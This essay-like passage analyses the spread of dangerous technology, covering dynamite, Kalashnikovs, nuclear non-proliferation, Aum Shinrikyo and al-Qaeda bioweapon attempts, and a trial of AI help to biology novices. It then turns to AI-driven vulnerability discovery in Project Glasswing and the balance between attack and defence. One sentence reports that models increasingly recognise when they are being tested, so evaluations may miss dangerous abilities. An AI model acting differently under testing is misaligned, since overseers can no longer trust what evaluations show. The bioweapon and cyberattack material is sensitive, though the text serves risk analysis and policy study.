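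The Kalashnikov rifle was light, simple and very reliable, and it let small groups match government soldiers at close range. Cronin cited figures showing that rebels won 34.9% of their wars between 1900 and 1949 and 55% after 1950. She thought the Kalashnikov was an important reason for the increase but not the only one. It is hard to credit the rifle with too much of the increase, because the Soviets kept it to themselves for the first several years of the later period. The European empires were also exhausted after the Second World War, and both superpowers were arming rebels with whatever weapons they had.

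Cronin estimated that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year. That seems too high, because public health researchers estimated that guns of all kinds killed about 250,000 people outside war in 2016, including suicides, and handguns must account for a large share of those deaths. But the Kalashnikov has clearly killed far more people than dynamite terrorism did. It has also spread five to ten times as widely as its nearest rival, the American M-16, and appears on the flag of Mozambique.

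States that handed out Kalashnikov rifles often had them turned against them. Governments have since agreed to curb the illegal trade in small arms, but this can do little about the tens of millions of rifles already in circulation, many of which will work for decades. Cheap rifles didn't bring down governments that already worked well. Finland has equipped its conscripts with a version of the Kalashnikov since the 1960s and has remained one of the most orderly countries, while in Somalia the same kind of rifle helped militias replace the state.

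### Why some weapons catch on

Cronin used dynamite and the Kalashnikov to build a theory of "lethal empowerment", meant to predict which new technologies will become popular tools of political violence. As Hammes summarised it, terrorists and rebels look for weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple, effective, and easy to carry and hide. It also helps if a weapon is useful in many settings, has symbolic power, can be used in unexpected ways, and works well with other new technologies. Dynamite, for example, spread at the same time as the mass-market newspaper, which carried news of each bombing to people who might imitate it.

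Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* extends the argument to digital technologies. Small groups can now mobilise people, strike at a distance and coordinate complex systems, all of which used to require a national army. In 2017 the Islamic State flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours, many with cheap commercial models, and almost stopped the Iraqi army from moving.

The Kalashnikov's history shows how much a weapon's spread depends on access. The rifle was as light and simple in 1950 as in 1960, but it spread only after a government decided to share it. Cronin's list of traits is also hard to test, because she didn't say how many a weapon needs or which matter most, and she built the theory mainly on two weapons that succeeded. She partly addressed that last problem by examining rival explosives, such as guncotton and gelignite, that terrorists never took up to the same extent.

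A larger difficulty is that the theory predicts how popular a weapon will be, not how dangerous. Thousands of people have to choose a weapon before it becomes popular, but a pathogen that could kill a billion people would need only one user, whether or not it appealed to anyone else.

Deborah Avant objected that Cronin trusted states too much. She pointed to governments' use of drones for killings that many observers thought illegal, and to leaders who spread falsehoods through social media. She also thought Cronin had neglected other ways of governing technology, such as the Global Network Initiative, in which companies, campaigners and academics work together to limit online repression and violence.

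Much of the historical evidence supports Avant. Kings gained the most from siege cannon, and only governments have ever used nuclear weapons. Cronin's own book describes the Pennsylvania National Guard bringing a Gatling gun, an early machine gun, to a steel strike in 1892. Her focus on private violence is reasonable in an account of terrorism but less so in her policy advice, because states would carry out the regulation she recommends. However, a voluntary group of companies and professors probably could not have done much about dynamite.

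### Nuclear weapons

For a few years after 1945, statesmen seriously discussed ensuring that no country had nuclear weapons. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international body would control uranium and other raw materials, and only that body could carry out dangerous nuclear work. According to Hatz, research by Zaidi and Dafoe found that proposals normally dismissed as naive were considered between 1944 and 1951 because the bomb had been such a shock.

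The plan failed as the Cold War began. Zaidi and Dafoe blamed distrust between the powers, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, also cited in Hatz's review, emphasised that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The suspicion was reasonable, since the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have given up the chance to build any.

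The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. Other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. Boudreaux and colleagues argued that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

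It has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The pace of proliferation is revealing too:

| Period | Countries that built a first weapon | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1969 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel | about 4 years |
| 1970–2026 | India, South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea | about 14 years |

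The dates for Israel and South Africa are estimates, because neither announced its first weapon. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. Proliferation slowed while the science became easier to learn, so something other than a lack of scientific knowledge must have held countries back.

The treaty was only one reason so few countries built nuclear weapons. American allies such as Germany and Japan had less need for a bomb because the United States promised to defend them, and bomb material remained hard to make. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. Still, the treaty is the best example of a restriction that lasted. Unlike the ban of 1139, it had the support of powerful governments and a scarce material to control.

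### How far the past is a guide

People can easily pick a historical case that suits their politics, citing uranium to support restriction or dynamite to argue that it is hopeless. Perrin's account of Japan shows that even a famous precedent may need checking. Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop it, and it is hard to detect. Hatz replied that an analogy can be useful even when it fails, because working out why a nuclear policy wouldn't suit AI teaches something about AI. This is true as long as people look for the differences before copying the policy.

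All these societies survived, though some of their governments fell. Their survival may not be a reliable guide to future technologies, mainly because none of the earlier ones was both easy to get and able to destroy a civilization. Dynamite and rifles were easy to get, but one attacker could usually kill dozens of people at most. The Hiroshima bomb killed perhaps 140,000, but building it took a huge government programme. The nearest exceptions are still far from Bostrom's threshold of devastation. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people with airliners. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that made nerve gas, killed far fewer despite its wealth.

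A second problem is that a civilization destroyed by its technology leaves no one to write its history. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets where people invent one dangerous technology each century, and each invention has a 10% chance of destroying them. After five centuries, about 590 planets would survive, and their historians would all record five dangerous inventions and no collapse. If the chance were only 1%, about 951 planets would survive, with the same record. Some philosophers would count our own survival as modest evidence for the lower risk, since that risk makes survival about 1.6 times as likely. Others think it proves nothing, because we couldn't have observed our own destruction.

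This bias applies fully only to disasters that leave nobody to record them. Historians can still count smaller ones, so we would know if lone attackers had often killed a hundred thousand people with older weapons. They haven't, which is fairly good evidence that dynamite and rifles never put civilization at much risk. It is poor evidence about contagious pathogens because, unlike dynamite, they can reproduce.

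## How many people would cause mass harm, and how many could

A weapon in many hands threatens civilization only if some of the people who could use it also want to. The expected number of such people is roughly

*N* × *m* × *a*

where *N* is the world's population, *m* is the share of people who want mass destruction and can't be deterred, and *a* is the share who could cause it. Bostrom guessed that *m* is more than one in a million, or about 8,300 people today. If only Sotos's 180,000 authors are capable, *a* is about one in 46,000. The expected overlap is then 0.18 of a person, so there is probably nobody in both groups. If one person in 1,000 were capable, the overlap would be about eight people.

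Multiplying the share of people who would cause mass harm by the share who could assumes that motive and ability are unrelated. But a person who wants a terrible weapon can learn to make one or recruit somebody who already knows how, as a few groups have tried to do, so the number of people with both motive and ability may be larger than this estimate.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is probably the closest real case to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help avert. Later he said only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, when the cult spent millions of dollars and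 won hardly any votes. By then members had already murdered a follower who wanted to leave, a lawyer, and the lawyer's wife and baby son.

Only about a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks. Many others staffed the cult's weapons factories, often without knowing what the factories were for. The few who were willing to kill therefore had the money and labour of thousands.

The cult was ready to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. Between 1990 and 1993 it released large quantities of what it believed were two biological weapons in the Tokyo area. Apparently nobody fell ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thought the cult had most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism, and would probably have failed at a later stage even if it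 had.

Aum Shinrikyo's chemists were more successful. In 1995 members of the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 6,252, according to a newspaper column quoted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes 2011). The column was about a study by Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and his colleagues, who had interviewed cult members in prison and later published a second edition of the study (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues 2012, *Aum Shinrikyo*).

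Danzig and his colleagues found that secrecy had hurt the programme. The leaders kept it hidden by doing most of the important work themselves, so they couldn't draw on many people's skills. Asahara's authority also gave people with poor judgement control of resources. The police were very lax, and Japan had no law that specifically banned making poison gas. But when the police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Fairly ordinary policing can therefore delay a secret programme considerably, even when the police don't know it exists.

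In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) took the cult's failure as a sign that biological mass murder is much harder than many had claimed. Danzig and his colleagues were less reassured, because the cult had also failed repeatedly before its chemical attacks worked. I doubt one case can settle this, especially since Bleek observed that the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task.

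### Al-Qaeda

Osama bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. The biological programme that followed had a starting budget of only $2,000 to $4,000, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, wrote in 1999 that the group had noticed such weapons only because "the enemy" kept saying how easy they were to make. The warnings had reached the people they were about, as in Szilard's dilemma. Asahara, after his own failures, decided instead that the Americans had exaggerated the danger to make groups like his waste their time.

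Al-Zawahiri thought hiring a specialist would be the fastest and cheapest method. He found a Pakistani microbiologist, who complained about money and said he couldn't get a dangerous strain, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His replacement, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the American invasion of 2001. He later asked someone at an Indonesian microbiology institute for help, but they refused. Harmouch (2026) gives a more alarming account, in which the two men did obtain anthrax strains and only the invasion stopped them. They didn't produce a usable weapon in either account.

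Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's search for al-Qaeda's weapons programmes, argued that its leaders chose weapons for their effect rather than their convenience. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, he recounted that al-Zawahiri cancelled a cyanide attack on the New York subway in favour of "something better". If he was right, the small number of chemical and biological attacks is poor evidence of a lack of interest, because the leaders passed over weapons they could get and failed to get the ones they wanted.

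Al-Qaeda wanted to overthrow governments across the Islamic world, and a pandemic would have killed the people it hoped to rule. A group may be willing to destroy an enemy's city and still have strong reasons not to release something it can't control. But some groups would ignore those reasons, such as Aum Shinrikyo, which believed its own members would survive the apocalypse.

### People who already had the means

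In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people and sickening 17 others. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He died in 2008, before any trial. A National Academies committee found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from (*Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). According to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011), the committee also disputed the FBI's claim that only Ivins had the necessary skill. It didn't judge whether he was guilty.

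If the investigators were right, the state had employed the attacker to protect people from such weapons, and he faced few of the obstacles that defeated Aum. Some of the letters included advice to take penicillin, though, so he may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible.

Airline pilots are a much larger group with the means to kill hundreds. In *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft*, Kenedi (2016) found 18 cases, excluding terrorism, in which someone apparently used an aircraft for murder and suicide, with 732 deaths in total. Pilots were responsible for 13 of the cases, six of which involved airliners. The true number of cases is probably higher, since investigators seldom call a crash deliberate without overwhelming evidence.

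Insurance Journal (2022) counted four confirmed or suspected cases of pilots deliberately crashing airliners since 2013, with 554 deaths. They include the Malaysian flight that vanished in 2014 and a China Eastern flight that crashed in 2022 with 132 people aboard. *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that American investigators' data, released in May 2026, showed the China Eastern plane's fuel switches had moved to "cutoff" at cruising altitude. China has not published a final report.

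Airlines made about 601 million flights between 2004 and June 2022, according to Intersec's *Pilot Mass-Murder Suicides*, so the four mass murder-suicides by pilots in that period amount to one in 150 million flights. But if the world had 300,000 airline pilots on average during those years, about one pilot in 1.4 million did this each year, or one in 46,000 over a 30-year career. With so few cases, the true annual rate per pilot could plausibly be anywhere from one in 500,000 to one in 5 million.

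These pilots had all passed medical examinations. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster* cites a survey in which 4.1% of airline pilots had recently thought about self-harm or being better off dead. At that rate, about 12,000 of the 300,000 pilots would have had such thoughts, yet only one pilot deliberately crashes an airliner every four or five years. An expert panel advising American regulators found no convincing evidence that screening for suicidal tendencies would prevent such crashes. Better screening of laboratory staff, which Bostrom hopes would help, may face the same difficulty.

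A second person seems to help more. Five of the six airliner pilots in Kenedi's review acted after they were left alone in the cockpit. In the sixth case, on a Japanese flight in 1982, the crew fought the captain for the controls and saved 147 lives. But having others present isn't always enough, since the China Eastern plane reportedly had three pilots in the cockpit.

### What the rates can predict

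Terrorism records lead to much lower estimates. The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks between 1970 and 2020. Yet Bleek, writing around 2010, knew of only two private efforts, Aum's and the anthrax letters, to make and spread airborne biological weapons.

To turn such counts into rates, suppose the world's adults have lived a combined 160 billion years since 1990. Aum's dozen attackers and the sender of the letters make 13 people, or one for every 12 billion years of adult life. A much broader count, of everyone who took part in a serious attempt to kill thousands, might reach 1,000 people, or one for every 160 million years. The table shows what Sotos's formula gives for each rate when 180,000 people can each end civilization.

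| People used for the estimate | Chance that one person acts in a year | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | 1 in 1.4 million | about 5 years |
| Participants in any attempt to kill thousands (assumed to be 1,000) | 1 in 160 million | about 620 years |
| Known makers or users of airborne biological weapons | 1 in 12 billion | about 46,000 years |

The highest rate is more than 8,000 times the lowest, and there are good reasons to distrust both. Nearly all the adults behind the lowest rate had no way of making a biological weapon, so we can infer little from their failure to try about what they would do if it were easy. The rate among people with the means could be far higher. If, over 50 years, 5,000 specialists had the skill and access to send the anthrax letters, one attack would mean a rate of one in 250,000 a year, which is higher than the pilots' rate. A single case is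 far too little evidence for a reliable estimate, but it shows how strongly the answer depends on whom we count.

The pilots' rate, by contrast, is probably an overestimate. Kenedi linked the crashes to private troubles such as debt, conflict at work, mental illness and failing relationships. Many of these pilots may have wanted mainly to die, and there is no sign that any of them wanted to end civilization. They also needed only a few minutes to act, whereas someone who has to spend months making a pathogen has time to recover, lose interest or get caught. That difference would shrink if a future weapon took only an afternoon to make.

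Imitation could raise any of these rates. Kenedi found some evidence that pilot suicides cluster after news of earlier ones. Two weeks after the Malaysian flight disappeared, another pilot turned off the transponder that identified his plane to air traffic control and flew out over the water. This gives some support to Bostrom's claim that the first attack with a new weapon would give other people the idea.

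Bostrom's guess of one in a million therefore looks reasonable, perhaps even low, for people who would kill themselves along with a few hundred strangers, but too high for people who would kill everyone, including their own families and allies. His argument about home-made nuclear bombs depends on there being many people of roughly the first kind, while a pathogen that could end civilization would require only one person of the second kind.

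### Skill that instructions don't convey

Tacit knowledge is skill that written instructions don't convey, such as how to ride a bicycle. People usually acquire it through practice or from a teacher. A biologist may be able to see that a dish of cells is unhealthy without being able to list the signs. Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). Even Aum's chief biologist, who had worked on viruses, lacked this feel for bacteria.

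A biological weapon also requires several different skills, which one person seldom has. The American and Soviet programmes employed large teams of specialists, and some of their lines of research still failed. If a project has five stages and an amateur has a 50% chance of getting through each, he would complete all five about 3% of the time. If better advice raised his chance at each stage to 70%, he would succeed about 17% of the time, so modest help at every stage could make a large difference.

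The need for tacit knowledge makes success less likely, but it isn't a permanent barrier. People can practise, watch videos or hire someone who has it. An AI model might also help teach it by answering questions and looking at photographs of failed experiments.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether AI models provide this kind of help. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Without being taught any biology, the participants had to work out how to do five tasks, such as growing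 cells and assembling DNA, that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used in the trial was harmless.

The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. Somewhat more AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% without AI), and they did so about six days sooner. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues combined the results statistically and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

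The trial showed no evidence that this factor of 1.4 compounds across stages. If it applied separately to each of five stages, the chance of completing them all would rise more than fivefold, but the combined estimate for completing the core tasks was only about 1.3, and very uncertain.

The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show hand movements. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to think the models helped them less, while people without AI increasingly believed they were missing out.

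The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as equipping a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project.

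One result counts against relying too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells with no teacher, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected, although this task was thought to require a mentor. Nine of the 153 novices completed all the core tasks within two months. That success rate of six per cent is low, but it would be alarming if a million people tried, because about 60,000 of them would succeed.

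### Newer models

AI models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, so the trial can't show how much they would help a novice now. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results to estimate the worst case, and pointed to newer biology tools that make fewer of the errors that held participants back.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recorded that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is much weaker than finding that the models would help, and a company can reasonably add safeguards on that basis without believing that the danger is likely. The tests may also miss dangerous abilities because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, according to the report.

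The trial and the companies' tests can be reconciled, because a model can outperform experts on written questions about laboratory work and still be of limited use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. That gap will probably narrow as models get better at guiding people, and it would matter much less if automated laboratories could do the work that now requires manual skill.

### Evidence that would change minds

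People who doubt that many could cause mass harm should worry more if novices using current models completed a whole harmless project, including finding the materials, much more often than novices without the models. They should also worry more if a small group without trained specialists nearly succeeded in a real attack. If a large enough repeat of the trial with current models found little benefit, it would reassure people who think many could cause mass harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% to 12%, researchers would need about 350 people in each group.

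Evidence about motive will be harder to get. Suppose 180,000 people could each end civilization and none of them tried for 20 years. With 95% confidence, this would rule out only attempt rates above about one per 1.2 million people a year. At a rate just below that, the chance that someone in the group would try in any given year would still be about one in seven. Bostrom's critics could fairly say that 20 years without an attempt had made his fears less plausible, but nobody could responsibly run that experiment.

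## Whether new technology helps attackers or defenders more

Someone who wants to cause mass harm and knows how still has to get past whatever defences their targets have. People who disagree about proliferation are therefore often disagreeing about the offence-defence balance.

A common measure of the balance is how much an attacker must spend to defeat a defender who spends a given amount. If it takes $3 million of attack to overcome $1 million of defence, the ratio is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, pointed out that this measure assumes the ratio is the same at every level of spending, so that $6 million would just overcome $2 million. They argued that the ratio often changes as both sides spend more.

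### Gaps in the wall

Their simplest example is a country that builds a wall along its border. Invaders can walk round the end of half a wall, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the Germans took advantage of the gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France would plausibly have gained more than Germany.

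Garfinkel and Dafoe made the idea precise with a model of an invasion. In it, a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one division from each side, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his troops evenly. The attacker concentrates his at as few points as possible and loses two soldiers for every defender there.

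Suppose two sides have equal forces, and the defender spreads his evenly over ten points while the attacker concentrates on one. With one division each, the defender has a tenth of a division at each point. The attacker loses a fifth of his division, and the other 0.8 gets through. With two divisions each, 1.2 get through. But with four each, only 0.8 of a division does, and with five each the defender has half a division at every point, which is enough to stop the attack completely.

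When both sides invest little, the attacker has the advantage because he can concentrate on gaps that the defender lacks the resources to fill. The advantage shifts as both invest more, because the defender eventually fills every gap. This shift occurs only if the defender can cover every point and a fully defended point stops an attack. In 1944 the Allies deceived the Germans about where they would land in France, so the Germans had to guard many beaches thinly. With far more troops on both sides, the Germans might have held every beach where they thought a landing plausible.

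### Finding software flaws

Software has a finite number of flaws, and once its makers repair one, nobody can use it against a machine that has the repair. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected the same pattern here. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, attackers find *A* of them, and defenders find and repair *D*, with each side searching at random. The number that attackers can use is

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

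because defenders have already repaired the rest. The table gives the results for a program with 100 flaws. Its last column, which goes beyond their model, is for a machine whose owner installs no repairs, and it assumes that attackers can learn about a flaw from the published repair.

| Flaws that each side finds | Usable against a repaired machine | Usable against an unrepaired machine |
|---|---|---|
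| 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 90 | 9 | 99 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more spending by both sides. At first they help attackers, who find flaws that defenders have missed. Once defenders can find most of the flaws, further improvements help defenders, provided they install the repairs. Owners who don't install repairs keep getting less safe as the tools improve.

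The model leaves out some important factors. If attackers and defenders use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders because they can repair the flaws that attackers are about to discover. But programmers keep writing new software with new flaws, so defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them.

Defenders cannot easily tell how close they are to finding every flaw, because nobody knows the total number, *N*. Researchers could estimate *N* by checking how often independent searches find the same flaws. If one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 20 are on both lists, then the first search found a quarter of the flaws in the second. This suggests that it found about a quarter of all the flaws and that *N* is around 400. Two searches with similar AI models would overlap more than independent ones, which would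 make the estimate too low.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The project gave selected defenders early access to Mythos, in an attempt to get them through the dangerous middle of that table before attackers had equally good tools. If attackers have found ten of the 100 flaws and defenders go from finding ten to finding 90, the number of flaws attackers can still use on repaired machines falls from nine to one.

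Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. These are the totals that Anthropic (2026) published for such software on 2 November:

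| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and less than 2% of all possible flaws. Some of the reported flaws had not gone through the outside check, because maintainers can ask for unchecked findings. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code did better. In three weeks, customers of one Anthropic security product used a publicly available model to repair more than 2,100 flaws.

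There were too few people to check and repair flaws, and Anthropic later said it would gradually shift its support towards fixing them and getting the repairs installed. Meanwhile, a long list of real but unrepaired flaws would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

Outsiders have questioned some of these figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), found it odd that so few flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust results whose details it wouldn't release. Garrity, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), checked the company's public records about five months into the project. Anthropic's summary page listed 421 repairs, but its detailed ledger listed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a program's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

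Anthropic's counts of serious flaws are therefore probably too high. As of May, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had upheld the model's serious rating for 62% of the flaws they examined. But most of the flaws seem to be real, and even half of 10,000 would be a lot. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better at this work than other models, but the evidence is against him. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

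### What attackers did in 2026

In February, before Mythos appeared, Bengio and colleagues reported that state-linked groups and other malicious actors were already using AI in cyberattacks, but considered it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Epoch AI later found that 21 major organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, disclosed over 3.5 times as many serious security flaws in June as in any month before the Mythos announcement. These disclosures could have given attackers many new targets.

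AI's effect on attacks was modest in the first half of 2026. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, compared those six months with the previous six, using data from his employer, the security company VulnCheck. The number of disclosed flaws rose by 45%, but the number newly known to have been exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. Only one of those 14 was among Glasswing's published flaws. Recorded Future (2026), another security company, found that most AI-enabled attacks in that period added to existing methods and did not run by themselves.

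Attacks often come months after a flaw is published, so these figures could look worse later. Some signs of this had already appeared. Garrity found that the median time between publication and known exploitation had fallen from 120 days in 2025 to 80. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

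Google's researchers recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). That is an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. The number of exploited flaws that the researchers considered high-risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in those eight months. Attackers had used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, but this percentage isn't very reassuring, because publishing more flaws that nobody attacks lowers it without making potential targets such as hospitals any safer.

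Google's researchers also found that AI-discovered flaws tended to be more serious than others. Half of them could let an attacker run their own programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. The researchers thought this was largely because defenders had pointed their AI tools at the most sensitive systems. In one case, a defensive AI tool found a flaw that attackers then exploited within four days of its disclosure.

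By November attackers were relying on AI more heavily. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes an AI system, discovered by Google, that attacked websites without human direction when their owners hadn't installed published security fixes. The FBI had just warned about a free AI hacking kit. Some of its users went from choosing a target to controlling the target's systems in under three hours, and in one campaign they stole the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Such tools are still easy to notice because they produce a lot of suspicious traffic, and they sometimes attack targets that don't exist.

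Even announcing a repair can be risky. In October, defenders using AI found two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind tens of millions of web applications. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* recounts that governments advised organisations to take affected systems offline until the repair was ready later that day. Details leaked more than 12 hours before the repair was due, and several European government websites went offline. The makers had sensibly given the warning so that people would be ready to install the repair quickly, but attackers also learned from it that there were flaws to look for.

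The year's evidence fits the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve fairly well. Attackers and defenders are both finding more flaws, and attackers' gains come mostly from unpatched machines. The evidence doesn't show that defenders will soon pull ahead, as they do later in the curve. More than 1,500 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were in AI-related software, much of it new, so programmers are still adding flaws quickly.

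### Pathogens

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but there are good reasons to think defenders have a harder time with them, because a pathogen copies itself while defenders have to protect people one at a time. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection, with no further action by the attacker.

If each case would otherwise infect *R* others, stopping an outbreak with a vaccine alone requires about 1 − 1/*R* of the population to be immune, which is two-thirds when *R* is 3. If the vaccine prevents only 80% of infections, health workers would then have to vaccinate 83% of people, or about 6.9 billion worldwide. This is slower than repairing software because vaccination takes factories, refrigerators, nurses and the patients' consent, while a software company can send a repair to a billion phones overnight.

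Vaccination is also less permanent than a software repair, because immunity can fade, babies are born without it, and a virus can change. Smallpox is the main exception. Vaccinators had eradicated it by 1980, helped by a vaccine with long-lasting effects and by the lack of any animal host in which the virus could survive. Eradication gave complete protection, but the final campaign took more than a decade, and doctors had been vaccinating against the disease since the 1790s.

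Finding threats first is also less useful in biology than in software. A company that discovers a flaw in its software can usually repair it within weeks, whereas a scientist who discovers how to make a virus deadlier may have given attackers a recipe years before anybody has a vaccine. Leicht and Phillips-Robins noted that stockpiles and resilient buildings also take a long time to prepare, and they thought perfect resilience to pathogens was nearly impossible.

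Making a biological weapon takes practical skill that even well-funded groups have lacked. Attackers have so far been very unlikely to get as far as releasing one, and their advantage comes mainly after a release. Better tools could make this first step easier without making a vaccine any quicker to distribute.

### Missiles and drones

Missile defence may favour attackers more and more as both sides spend. If an attacker fires *A* missiles, a defender fires *D* interceptors spread evenly among them, and each interceptor has a probability *P* of hitting its missile, the number that get through is

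*A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of the missiles get through. That means one missile gets through in an attack of 25, and ten in an attack of 250. If one hit is enough to sink a ship, the defender fares much worse in the larger attack, even with the same ratio of interceptors to missiles. The defender could avoid this only by filling the air with so many interceptors that no missile could pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that this was possible, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

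They were less sure about drones. A defending drone can wait in the air, coordinate with others and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough swarm might cover all the approaches to the place it defends. They thought it plausible, but far from certain, that very large swarms would eventually favour the defence.

In a long war, cost may decide whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage. If an interceptor costs *i* and hits with probability *q*, the defender spends *i*/*q* on average for each drone destroyed. When this is more than the drone costs, an attacker with a similar budget can make the defender run out of money first.

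The war in Ukraine shows how quickly the cost advantage can shift from attackers to defenders. Estimates published in 2025 put the price of a Russian Shahed-type attack drone at roughly $20,000 to $50,000, and that of a Patriot interceptor missile at around $4 million. If the drone costs $40,000, Russia can buy 100 of them for the price of one Patriot. But Ukraine also began using small interceptor drones that cost perhaps $2,000 to $5,000 each. Even if each costs $5,000 and only one in three hits, destroying a $40,000 Shahed costs $15,000 on average, well under half its price.

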